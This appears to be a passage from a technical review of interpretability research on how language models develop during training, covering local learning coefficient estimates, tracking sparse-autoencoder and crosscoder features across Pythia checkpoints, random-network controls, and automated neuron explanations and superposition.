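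| Network | Steps | What the team found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Predictions come to match how often one token follows another |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Common longer phrases; token positions begin to matter |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads develop; the LLC falls |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | After 17,000 | No significant change |
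| Regression | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero, the best guess without using the examples |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the examples in the prompt |
| Regression | 40,000–320,000 (two stages) | Many normalisation weights shrink to zero; the LLC falls |
| Regression | After 320,000 | No significant change |

The loss doesn't show everything that changed during the regression network's long decline in LLC. The network kept improving on typical prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs. Hoogland and colleagues think shrinking normalisation weights explain part of the decline, because many other weights then stop affecting the output. But the simple Bayesian account describes moves to regions with a higher LLC, and they accept that stages with a falling LLC still lack a full theoretical explanation.

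Other random seeds produced similar divisions, but the match between stages and mechanisms is loose and only a correlation. The team chose which changes to look for after they had the boundaries, and many things change in a network that is learning quickly. They also didn't intervene on the LLC to see whether the structures would change in response. Still, the curve helped them find periods worth investigating without having to know the mechanisms first.

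### One head at a time

An LLC for the whole network can show when something changed, but not where. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) narrows the measurement in two ways. For the weight-refined LLC, researchers disturb the weights of one component, such as an attention head, and hold all the others fixed. For the data-refined LLC, they use the loss on a particular kind of text, such as computer code. They can also combine the two, for example to measure how tightly code constrains one head.

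The team tried this on two-layer attention-only language models like the one in the earlier study. The heads' curves began alike and then diverged. A clustering program, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched the types people had assigned from the heads' behaviour. These types were previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads, and "multigram" heads, which help to predict common sequences of tokens that need not be adjacent. The match is a little less impressive because the multigram type included every head that fitted none of the other descriptions. The type did have some independent support, though. In the second layer, heads with a higher LLC at the end of training had memorised more multigrams, while those with a lower one followed short rules such as induction or bracket matching.

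Two induction heads finished training with almost equal weight-refined LLCs, but when the LLCs were measured on code, one was much higher than the other. Wang and colleagues predicted that the head with the higher value had specialised in patterns common in code. They then ablated each head, and the predictions that suffered most without this one tended to involve punctuation and special characters.

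The refined LLC also led to the discovery of a new circuit. Wang and colleagues measured the heads on data generated by a one-layer transformer, which can predict only simple multigrams. During the third stage, the refined LLC of the first layer's multigram heads began to fall on this data. This was surprising because ablation showed that these heads served mainly to predict multigrams throughout training. The team guessed that the heads were forgetting simple multigrams as they began to supply information to multigram heads in the second layer, which were learning harder ones such as nested brackets.

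They tested the guess with path patching, a kind of ablation that changes only what one component receives from another. Replacing the first-layer heads' usual input to a bracket-matching head with an average raised the loss on nested brackets, starting at about the point in training when the curves had suggested a change of role. By the end of training, the same replacement had little effect on brackets that were not nested.

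This is the best example so far of the LLC suggesting a mechanism that other methods then supported. However, it comes from a very small network without the feed-forward blocks that make up much of an ordinary language model. Wang and colleagues also say they cannot guarantee that their estimates are accurate, although they have reason to trust how the estimates rank the heads.

### A sampler that wandered off

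Researchers have applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights, but without an independently established circuit to compare the results with. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, set out to establish such a circuit in the billion-weight Pythia model. They also checked whether the usual sampling procedure stays close enough to the trained weights to measure anything about them. The team used generative AI tools to help with the software and with organising the experiments, but made the measurements with fixed programs.

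The sampler failed this check badly, in effect destroying the network whose surroundings it was supposed to explore. For an initial sweep of the model, the team had adapted the noisy-step procedure, using its own settings. The team later found that this version moved the weights by a median of 4.76 times the typical size of a weight. At the final checkpoint, the loss on the team's bracket task (described below) was 1.38 before the disturbance and averaged 10.56 during it, close to the 10.8 of an untrained network.

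The default settings of the standard software for LLC estimation did not solve the problem. The team checked 48 sampling runs with these settings, and none ended in the region where the network's predictions were still intact. With the smaller of two step sizes, the noisy steps fine-tuned the model on the test batch, so the loss often fell and most of the estimates were negative. Pulling the weights back hard enough to keep them close to their starting values made the gradient negligible, so the results contained little except the sampler's own noise.

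This kind of failure can be mistaken for a real result. If every disturbed network ends up at about the same high loss, the estimate is roughly a constant minus the checkpoint's own loss, and its curve over training is the loss curve upside down. In the sweep, the correlation between the whole-model estimate and the negative of the loss was 0.99. The resemblance was much weaker after step 2,000, and the loss alone did not explain the estimates for single components, so the estimates reflected something besides the loss. They still did not measure the local quantity that the theory describes.

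Ji and colleagues did not rerun the studies of two-layer models, which used different settings on much smaller networks, so their result doesn't overturn those studies. It does mean that anyone reporting an LLC curve should also report how far the sampler moved the weights and how that affected the predictions.

### Comparing the geometry with a circuit

The test case was bracket matching. The model read the prefix "Brackets:" followed by a string of four kinds of nested bracket, and the team scored its predictions wherever a closing bracket came next. The correct closing bracket is the one that matches the most recent bracket still open. At the end of training, the model's top prediction was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which were usually also legal. Among the four closing brackets, it ranked the correct one first at 86% of positions.

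The team located the circuit without using any geometry. The model has 16 layers, each with eight attention heads and one feed-forward block, making 144 components in all. The team ablated each one, then found which components they needed to restore to a damaged model to recover most of its performance. Using further tests, they assigned roles to 26 components. Early ones encode the token and update a record of which brackets are open, several heads in the middle and later layers look up the required type, and later blocks convert that type into a prediction. As a check, the team removed the record of open brackets from the activations of the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions hardly changed it.

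To avoid the faulty sampler, Ji and colleagues applied small random displacements to one component at a time and kept only those that left the predictions nearly unchanged. They measured the rise in "loss" as the departure from the checkpoint's own predictions, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They also computed the Fisher information, the ordinary curvature of this loss, for all 144 components at all 154 public checkpoints. If $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$ and $r$ is the typical size of a displacement, then for a purely quadratic loss the LLC estimate is

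$$q = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{2\,\big(\mu_i + 1/(\tau r^2)\big)}$$

With $\tau r^2 = 1000$, a direction of curvature 1 contributes almost exactly 1/2, one of curvature 0.001 contributes 1/4, and one of curvature 0.00001 contributes about 0.005. The formula roughly counts the constrained directions when $\tau r^2$ is large, and is proportional to the Fisher trace (the sum of the curvatures over all directions) when $\tau r^2$ is small.

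At the final checkpoint, the components' LLC estimates and ablation effects had a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation). The estimates used a small $\tau r^2$ and had a correlation of 0.997 with the Fisher trace, so here the two were practically the same quantity. On brackets in natural text, the correlation with ablation effects fell to 0.16, though this sample had only 177 scored positions. The correlations also depended on the choice of units, rising to 0.86 on the bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text when the displacements had a fixed absolute size.

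Only the result over training bears on whether geometry can reveal when a mechanism forms. For each component, the team compared changes in the Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in the effect of ablating that component, adjusting for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step. The median partial rank correlation was 0.51, and the correlation was positive for 97% of the components. The team remeasured 33 components on a second batch of strings and got similar results.

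But most of this agreement was not specific to the component. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's ablation history with the median history of the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50. With the history of another component chosen at random, it was 0.26. Some of the agreement was specific, since a component's own history did better than the typical mismatched one in 82% of cases. The 26 circuit components scored 0.56 and the other 118 scored 0.49, a difference too small to help much in finding the circuit.

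A component's Fisher trace can rise because of changes elsewhere in the network, so a rising curve does not show that the component itself has changed. The team built hybrid networks from pairs of checkpoints to see where changes in the trace came from. The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier parts of the network for 35%, and later parts for 44%.

### What the LLC adds to curvature

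The count of constrained directions, which is closest to the theory's LLC, was more specific to each component. For large $\tau r^2$, its changes had a median correlation of 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and only 0.13 with the model-wide trend. But it worked poorly for components inside the circuit, where it was most needed. Its correlation with the ablation effect was 0.09 for those components, compared with 0.47 for components outside the circuit.

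Ji and colleagues explain this with a one-weight example. The output is $s\theta$ and $\theta$ is trained to 1, so the loss rises as $\frac{1}{2}s^2(\theta-1)^2$. The LLC is 1/2 for any positive $s$, but setting $\theta$ to zero raises the loss by $s^2/2$, which can be tiny or enormous depending on $s$. The LLC therefore counts constraints without measuring how much the loss depends on them. On this account, the circuit components mostly grew stronger along directions that the data already constrained.

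The count also kept rising with $\tau$, when in theory it should level off at $\lambda$. The curvatures in Pythia ranged continuously from large to very small, so raising $\tau$ kept adding directions to the count. These components therefore had no single LLC to report, because the estimate depended on the choice of $\tau r^2$.

Singular learning theory is meant to improve on curvature in directions such as $u^4$, but these hardly mattered close to the trained weights. At $\tau r^2 = 10{,}000$, the fourth-order correction was typically 0.03% of the estimate, and its changes over training followed a trend common to the whole model. The team did find a weak signal beyond curvature, using an extension of the theory rather than the LLC itself. This higher-order measure of how two components interact had a correlation of about 0.15 with the effect of ablating both together, compared with 0.05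 for control pairs.

The most specific measure was much simpler. It is the curvature with respect to a single number, the strength of the component's output. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the ablation effect. This is not very surprising, since turning an output down slightly is a small version of removing it.

Hoogland and colleagues, by contrast, reported that standard curvature statistics for their regression network did not show the stage boundaries that were clear in the LLC. Both results could be right, because the regression study measured a whole network of 50,000 weights, while Ji and colleagues measured components of a much larger one on a single task, in a single training run. Alternatively, the regression study's LLC estimates may have come from displacements large enough to leave the region where curvature describes the loss. Repeating that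 study while recording the displacements would help decide between these explanations.

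## Following learned features from checkpoint to checkpoint

The LLC and curvature measure how tightly training has constrained a component, but not what the component represents. To find that out, researchers can train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on a layer's activations, which gives a list of candidate features. If they repeat this at every checkpoint, it isn't obvious how to match the features on one list to those on the next.

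### The correspondence problem

Suppose a layer marks plural nouns along the direction (1, 0), so that "teachers" produces the activations (3, 0). By the next checkpoint, training has rotated the layer's output by 90 degrees, and "teachers" produces (0, 3). If the later layers have adjusted to this rotation, the network makes the same predictions as before. But the dot product of the activations with the old direction has fallen from 3 to 0, and a researcher who measured only that direction would wrongly conclude that the network no longer represented plural nouns.

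A new SAE could find the new direction, but it lists its features in an arbitrary order, so feature 512 at one checkpoint is unrelated to feature 512 at the next. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) add in *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* that two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. Some differences between the lists therefore don't reflect changes in the network.

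One remedy is to match the lists of features afterwards. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained separate SAEs at seven checkpoints of two Pythia models, and matched features by when they were active instead of by their directions. They ran neighbouring checkpoints on the same 20,000 tokens, correlated the activations of every pair of features across the two, and chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. If a pair's correlation was below 0.5, they counted the old feature as dead and the new one as born. The numbers of births and deaths therefore depend partly on that threshold.

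### Reusing one SAE, or passing it on

The cheapest way to keep a common numbering is to train one SAE and apply it everywhere. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

where $\hat h$ is the reconstruction of the activations $h$ and the $z_i$ are the features' coefficients. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses such an SAE as a baseline for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. It has 256 features and learns only from the original model. At each later checkpoint, the frozen SAE encodes the average activations over 115 neutral prompts, and subtracting the original model's values shows which features have become stronger or weaker.

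Using a frozen list of feature directions across checkpoints is reasonable as long as the directions stay roughly in place, though the list has no entry for a feature that fine-tuning creates. The method works poorly over a whole pretraining run. When He and colleagues trained an SAE on the final token weights of the 160-million-parameter Pythia, it reconstructed the early checkpoints poorly. Thirty-two separate SAEs each fitted their own checkpoint, but they used many more features at a time and did not number their features consistently with one another.

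Xu and colleagues' compromise, SAE-Track, trains an SAE on the first checkpoint, then uses it as the starting point for the SAE at the second checkpoint, and so on. Each SAE minimises the same loss as before. In the plural example, the quarter turn would happen over many small steps, so each SAE would start with a direction that was only slightly wrong. The team supports this with a proof that activations change little per training step when the learning rate is small enough. Starting from the previous SAE also saves computation. On a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the first SAE took 300 million tokens to train and the later ones took 5 or 15 million each.

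Checkpoints are many steps apart, however, and later in that run the team used only every fifth one, or one every 5,000 steps. Some features kept their number but changed their meaning. An old direction might have gained a new use in the network, or the number might have moved to a different feature in the SAE. Tracking alone cannot distinguish these two cases. Xu and colleagues describe SAE-Track as a tool for study that doesn't enforce strict tracking.

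They checked whether the order of training the SAEs had produced their results. Early features might have filled the list and left no room for later ones, so they repeated the procedure backwards from the final checkpoint. The overall pattern of formation and alignment was the same. This control is useful for any chained method, although it tests only the general trend and not the history of each feature.

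### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is an SAE trained on several checkpoints or models at once, so that they share one list of features. Lindsey and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for comparing layers and models. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, adapted it to a training run. Their crosscoder takes the activations $h^c$ that every checkpoint $c$ produces for the same token and computes a single set of coefficients $z_i$ from all of them. It then reconstructs each checkpoint with that checkpoint's own directions $d_i^c$, plus a constant $b^c$:

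$$\hat h^c = b^c + \sum_i z_i\, d_i^c$$

Training minimises the total error over all checkpoints, plus a penalty $\Omega$ for using features:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_c \|h^c-\hat h^c\|^2 + \lambda \sum_c \sum_i \Omega\big(z_i\,\|d_i^c\|\big)$$

One feature can reconstruct "teachers" both before and after the quarter turn, using a coefficient of 3 with the direction (1, 0) before and (0, 1) after. At a checkpoint where the network doesn't represent plurals, any nonzero direction would increase both the error and the penalty, so training shrinks its length to almost zero. The length of $d_i^c$ therefore indicates how strongly the feature is present at checkpoint $c$.

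The coefficients are computed from all checkpoints together, so a late checkpoint can activate a feature that the early ones lack. The method therefore relies on the length of a feature's direction at each checkpoint to show how strongly that checkpoint represents the feature. Ge and colleagues tested the lengths by training linear classifiers to predict, from one checkpoint's activations alone, whether a feature was active. The classifiers tended to make smaller errors when the direction was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87 between length and error.

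They used 32 of Pythia's 154 checkpoints, including all 20 from before step 10,000, and studied a middle layer in each of two models, one with 160 million weights and one with 6.9 billion. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features. Each feature has 768 numbers for reading and 768 for writing at every checkpoint, so the crosscoder needs about 4.8 billion weights to analyse one layer of a network that has 160 million in total.

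Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, kept the cost down by comparing two or three checkpoints at a time, in billion-weight models from the Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM families. They chose checkpoints around sharp changes in accuracy or activations. To find features that mattered for subject-verb agreement, they estimated how much the network's preference for the correct verb would fall if a feature's coefficient were zero. If $E_i^c$ is this effect at checkpoint $c$, the feature's share of importance there is

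$$r_i^c = \frac{|E_i^c|}{\sum_{c'} |E_i^{c'}|}$$

A share of 1 means the feature affects agreement at only one of the checkpoints. The formula ignores signs, so it doesn't distinguish between a feature that helps and one that hurts.

### From tokens to concepts

All three teams found that features tied to particular tokens come before more abstract ones. Xu and colleagues describe a feature for "firm" that was active on both "hold firm" and "oil firm" at the first checkpoint. By the end, the examples that activated it most strongly all concerned companies. In their sample, features for single tokens were present from the start, while features for wider concepts, such as user authentication, formed gradually.

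To measure this, they took the 25 texts that most activated a feature at the final checkpoint. At each checkpoint, they measured how similar the network's activations on these texts were to one another, then subtracted the similarity between randomly chosen texts. For most concepts, the difference rose smoothly. Part of the rise may come from choosing texts that activated the feature strongly at the end of training. Also choosing texts at an intermediate checkpoint would show how large this effect is.

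Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features. One existed in the untrained network, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. The other began to form around step 1,000. Before then, the network had mostly learned how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. They found the same two groups with two other random seeds, a GPT-2 model, different text for the crosscoder, and half as many checkpoints.

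Within the second group, complex features had a modest tendency to come later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5, and its ratings correlated at 0.31 with when the features peaked, accounting for about a tenth of the variation. Using simple rules to identify known types of feature showed a clearer order. In the larger model, features that depend on the previous token arose between about steps 1,000 and 5,000, and induction features mostly between 10,000 and 100,000.

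Those induction features appear surprisingly late. At Pythia's batch size, the transition in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would fall between about steps 1,200 and 2,400. The two studies measured different things in different models, so they needn't conflict. The circuit may form early and supply many specific features later, so the step at which those features appear shouldn't be taken as the step at which the circuit forms.

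Bayazit and colleagues' examples from Pythia show a similar shift towards grammatical categories. The columns give each feature's share of importance after 1, 4 and 286 billion training tokens, or roughly steps 500, 2,000 and 143,000.

| What the feature responds to | 1B | 4B | 286B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", including in "manned" | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
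| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

People wrote these descriptions after reading the text that activated each feature most. The team acknowledges that this method is partly subjective. Features that mattered early and late but not in between, such as "man", were generally harder to interpret.

In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some early features were specific to one language, while later ones were shared by several. The overlap between the most important features for English, French, Spanish and Portuguese fell at the middle checkpoint and then rose. Hindi shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those concerned punctuation and brackets.

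### Directions settle late

In Ge and colleagues' crosscoder, most features changed direction around step 1,000, turning nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They turned more slowly after that, and their final directions still resembled those from just after the first turn. The first turn came at about the time He and colleagues saw the token weights reorganise. Pythia's public checkpoints around that step are too far apart to show how abrupt the turn was.

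The meaning of a feature can settle before its direction does. Xu and colleagues saw many directions continue to drift after the kind of text that activated the feature had stopped changing. Stecher and colleagues found a stronger version of this in about 50 persistent features in each of their two models. The pattern of when these features were active at step 1,000 already correlated strongly with the pattern at the end of training, but their directions were little closer to the final ones than random directions would be. Putting those early directions back into the smaller model's final checkpoint raised the loss by 0.96 nats, about as much as removing the features.

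However, Stecher and colleagues had selected these features for stable activity. They kept a feature only if their matching procedure, which correlates activity, could follow it through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0, so it is unsurprising that the selected features' activity settled early. A fair control would be to select features without using their activity over time, then compare how fast activity and direction settle. Xu and colleagues saw the same separation between activity and direction with a different tracking method, which makes it more believable.

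Persistence might also indicate which features matter most. In the larger model, removing the persistent features raised the loss by 0.52 nats, compared with 0.14 for an equally broad but less persistent group. In the smaller model the figures were 0.90 and 0.57, with overlapping uncertainty ranges. The team expected a group of narrow features to matter little, but removing them from the larger model raised the loss by 0.24 nats, more than removing the broad but less persistent group did. A feature's importance therefore doesn't depend on persistence alone.

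### When the ability stays and its parts change

Pythia's accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed roughly level. The features behind that accuracy continued to change, which a researcher tracking only accuracy would miss. Many of the features that Bayazit and colleagues found most important at 286 billion tokens had mattered little at 4 billion.

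Ge and colleagues followed this kind of replacement more closely in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns came first. Later, three other features were each the largest contributor at different times. One responded to the phrase between subject and verb, and the other two responded to the end of that phrase, one more accurately than the other. Removing a few tens of the most important features destroyed the network's performance, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. On a harder task, working out who receives something in a sentence with two names, removing the top features also severely reduced performance, but keeping only those features was not enough to preserve it.

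Attention heads can be replaced in the same way. Tigges and colleagues (2024) found that different heads could take over parts of a circuit during training while the algorithm stayed the same. In a related case, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that some induction heads later turn into heads of another type.

An apparent replacement of one feature by another can also be an artefact of the crosscoder. Ge and colleagues found three features that all responded to long repeated passages, each present during a different part of training. A larger crosscoder divided this concept among more features, although almost exactly one was active at any checkpoint after step 2,000. They suggest that the network was refining the concept, with later versions responding to slightly different text. Even so, the number of replacements depended on the crosscoder's size. Anyone who reports that one feature has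 replaced another should therefore repeat the analysis with crosscoders of several sizes, and check whether the two features have similar directions and respond to similar text.

### New features that are not new

Researchers also use crosscoders to compare a model before and after fine-tuning, often to find what the fine-tuning added. A feature that has only changed direction might be mistaken for a new one. In principle, a crosscoder can store the feature's old and new directions in one entry. But if the feature is also active on slightly different text after fine-tuning, two entries may fit better, and each will seem to belong to only one model. The sparsity penalty can also shrink a weak direction in the earlier model almost to zero, so that the feature looks new even though it was already there.

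A linear classifier trained on the earlier model's activations can test for both errors. If it can predict when the "new" feature is active, the earlier model already had the information. Another control is to give the crosscoder the same checkpoint twice, with one copy's activations rotated by a known amount. Any feature it assigns to only one copy is a false positive.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a related test for a crosscoder designed to find the effects of narrow fine-tuning. When there was no real change to find, the method didn't produce a separate group of strongly changed features. It also found at least one feature with a confirmed causal effect in all ten fine-tuned test models, while the SAE-based alternatives did so in four to six. The paper describes this as a false-positive rate of 0%, but it counts a failure when a method finds no causal feature, which is a missed discovery.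 A method could score 0% and still report many false features. The test without a real change is better evidence on false positives.

The opposite mistake is to treat different features as shared. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with one that uses only some of its weights for each token, and concludes that a standard crosscoder overestimates how much the models share when their activations differ greatly. Early and late checkpoints may pose the same problem because feature directions turn so far between them. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) includes a variant intended to reduce this bias. It reserves 10% of the feature list for features that must have the same direction in both models and lets them be active more often, which leaves the rest of the list freer to describe differences. But forcing directions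 to match would be a poor choice for checkpoints on either side of step 1,000, because the same feature may have turned by nearly 90 degrees. A better check there is to ablate a supposedly shared feature at both checkpoints and see whether the same predictions change.

### What a random network can score

Even a good match between checkpoints doesn't show that training created the features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies with random weights. A language model described a sample of features from each SAE, then used the descriptions to judge where in a text each feature was active. In the largest model, the scores for these judgements overlapped between the trained and random networks, and the SAEs reconstructed the activations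 about equally well. The trained networks had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

An SAE can still find a feature for "blue" in a network with random layers because the network converts each token into a fixed list of numbers before its first layer. "Blue" enters as the same list every time, and the random layers scramble that list in a consistent way. When the team instead gave each occurrence of a token fresh random numbers, the scores fell to near chance.

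Any study of how features form therefore needs a random network as a control. The checkpoint from step 0 can serve as one, but its weights may be on a different scale from those of a trained network. Heap and colleagues also drew new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and on several measures these networks looked more like the trained network than step 0 did. A study that uses only step 0 as its control might mistake the effects of larger weights for learned features.

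Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. If a token $v$ accounts for a fraction $p_v$ of the activity, the spread is the entropy

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v$$

which is 0 for a feature active on one token and about 2.1 for one equally active on eight. In trained networks, features became less tied to single tokens from layer to layer. In random networks they mostly remained tied to one or a few. High entropy is not proof of an abstract concept, though, since activity spread over unrelated tokens would also score highly.

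These results limit what we can conclude from the order in which features appear. A random network would also produce the token features that Xu and colleagues found at the first checkpoint and the features that Ge and colleagues found before training. About a third of the persistent features that Stecher and colleagues found were already weakly active at step 0. The evidence that training builds abstract features therefore comes from features that appear later and that a random network doesn't have.

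## Using language models to explain neurons and features

Neurons don't come with descriptions of what they respond to, and neither do the features that a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder finds. Bayazit and colleagues described their features by hand, but nobody could do this for every neuron in a large network. Since 2023, researchers have therefore used language models to describe each neuron or feature from the texts that activate it, mostly in networks that have finished training.

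### Explain, simulate and score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, introduced the standard procedure at OpenAI. They used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 first received passages on which a neuron was strongly active, with the activation at each token rescaled to a number from 0 to 10, and wrote a short explanation such as "names of rivers". GPT-4 then received the explanation without the activations, and predicted a number from 0 to 10 for every token in other passages. The score is the correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

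$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}$$

Here $\bar a$ and $\bar s$ are the averages. Take the sentence "The ferry crossed the Danube", with one token per word, and three explanations of the same neuron:

| | The | ferry | crossed | the | Danube | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 9 | |
| "Names of rivers" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.79 |
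| "Rivers and boats" | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0.99 |
| "First word of a sentence" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

The real activations average 3 and differ from that average by −3, 3, −3, −3 and 6. For "names of rivers", the predictions average 2 and differ from that average by −2, −2, −2, −2 and 8. If we multiply the two differences for each token and add up the results, we get 60. The squared differences add up to 72 for the real activations and 80 for the predictions, so the score is $60/\sqrt{72\times 80}$, or 0.79. Its square, about 0.62, is the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions account for. Halving all the predictions would give the same score, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

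The choice of passages matters as much as the formula. Using only strongly activating passages hardly tests whether the explanation also predicts when the neuron is inactive, and on random passages most neurons are inactive nearly all the time. The team's more generous score therefore combined both kinds. Even so, the explanations accounted for more than half of the variation in only 5,203 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or 1.7%. That threshold corresponds to a correlation of about 0.71, which the "names of rivers" explanation would have met.

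A low score may mean that the neuron has no short description, that GPT-4 missed a good one, or that GPT-4 wrote a good one and then applied it badly.

### Cheaper tests, and what a high score can miss

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the model must predict a number for every token. Paulo and colleagues (2024), at the research group EleutherAI, popularised two tests that need less compute. In detection, a judge model uses the explanation to predict which passages in a set activate the feature. In fuzzing, a program highlights some tokens, and the judge predicts whether they are the ones on which the feature is active. Both tests need only yes-or-no answers and discard most of the information about how strongly the feature activates.

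Detection scores depend heavily on the passages used for contrast. Suppose a neuron is active only on text about Colorado, and the explanation is "US states". If the test consists of 50 passages about Colorado and 50 random ones, two of which mention other states, a careful judge gets 98 out of 100 right. With 50 passages about Utah and Texas instead of the random ones, the same judge gets 50 right, which is no better than chance.

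A second problem is that most of the passages a judge flags can be wrong when a neuron is rarely active. If a neuron is active in one passage per thousand, a judge that is right 95% of the time about both active and inactive passages will flag about 51 passages per thousand, only about one of them correctly.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, combined detection with harder tests. They studied the finished model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, using AI agents to run experiments on its neurons and write the descriptions. A judge given a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, though the comparison passages were random text.

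In their simulation test, they ablated the neuron, substituted activations that a model had predicted from the description, and measured how much of the increase in loss this reversed. They report a score of 73%. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.10 and the best possible substitute could reverse 0.08 of that, a simulation that reversed 0.058 would score 73%. This is better evidence than a correlation because it weights each error in the predicted activations by how much the network depends on them, but the score covers only strong activations. They also had a model write new text from the description, and this text activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a 10-billion-token corpus. That result rules out a description that is merely vague, but the test can't reveal a second function that the description leaves out.

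These explanations all describe what activates a neuron, but its effect on the model's output can be simpler. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that raises the probability of the word "John", both in text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention "John". Someone who read only the passages that activate it would see computer security and the Bible, and might well give up on explaining the neuron.

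Shone and Dunlap also cite Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021), who found that explanations of neurons changed with the dataset. A good explanation score isn't evidence that a network learned anything during training, because Heap and colleagues' random networks also scored well.

### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In the best-known case, a neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google released in 2014, responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

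The leading explanation has been superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by assigning each feature to a combination of neurons. Suppose a network has two neurons and must represent three topics. Cars activate the first neuron, recipes activate the second, and Korean text activates both. Later layers can distinguish the topics unless a text is about both cars and recipes, which activates the same neurons as Korean text. If each topic occurs independently in one text per thousand, this confusion arises about once in a million texts. The network can therefore represent the third topic with very few errors, but anyone who examines only the first neuron will find that it responds to both cars and Korean text.

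The mixture of concepts that a neuron responds to is arbitrary. If one neuron responds to both cars and Korean text, the network could just as well have paired cars with recipes, so we can't infer from the shared neuron how the network relates cars to Korean. This is the main reason many researchers stopped trying to interpret individual neurons and instead trained sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

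There is good evidence for superposition in at least one part of language models, the output layer. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined this layer in GPT-2, Pythia and other open models. Every token had its own direction, the directions overlapped, and the overlap shrank as models got wider, at the rate the theory predicts. Some overlap is unavoidable there because these models have far more tokens than activations per position. This result about token directions doesn't settle whether the neurons inside the layers mix unrelated concepts.

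### The argument that networks are already clean

Nick Cammarata started the OpenAI project that explained 1.7% of GPT-2 XL and helped write the papers that made superposition the standard view. Now at Goodfire, he published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on 15 October 2026, an essay that argues he and the field had misread the evidence. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons have one main job and that researchers can study them directly, with AI agents running many of the experiments, without first training a second network to untangle them.

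Cammarata's first example is the cat and car neuron. An older explainer, *what are polysemantic neurons*, says that if the neuron represented a single concept such as sleekness, other sleek things should activate it too. It reports that researchers had found that only cats and cars did. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that foxes' faces and pool tables activate it, but a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

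The other evidence from InceptionV1 is more systematic. When Cammarata and his colleagues first studied its last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons. He has since retrained the network with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. He judges 99–100% of the neurons in that layer of the retrained network easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If superposition caused the mixtures, each neuron in a smaller network should respond to more unrelated things. He reports that the smaller networks instead had coarser neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds.

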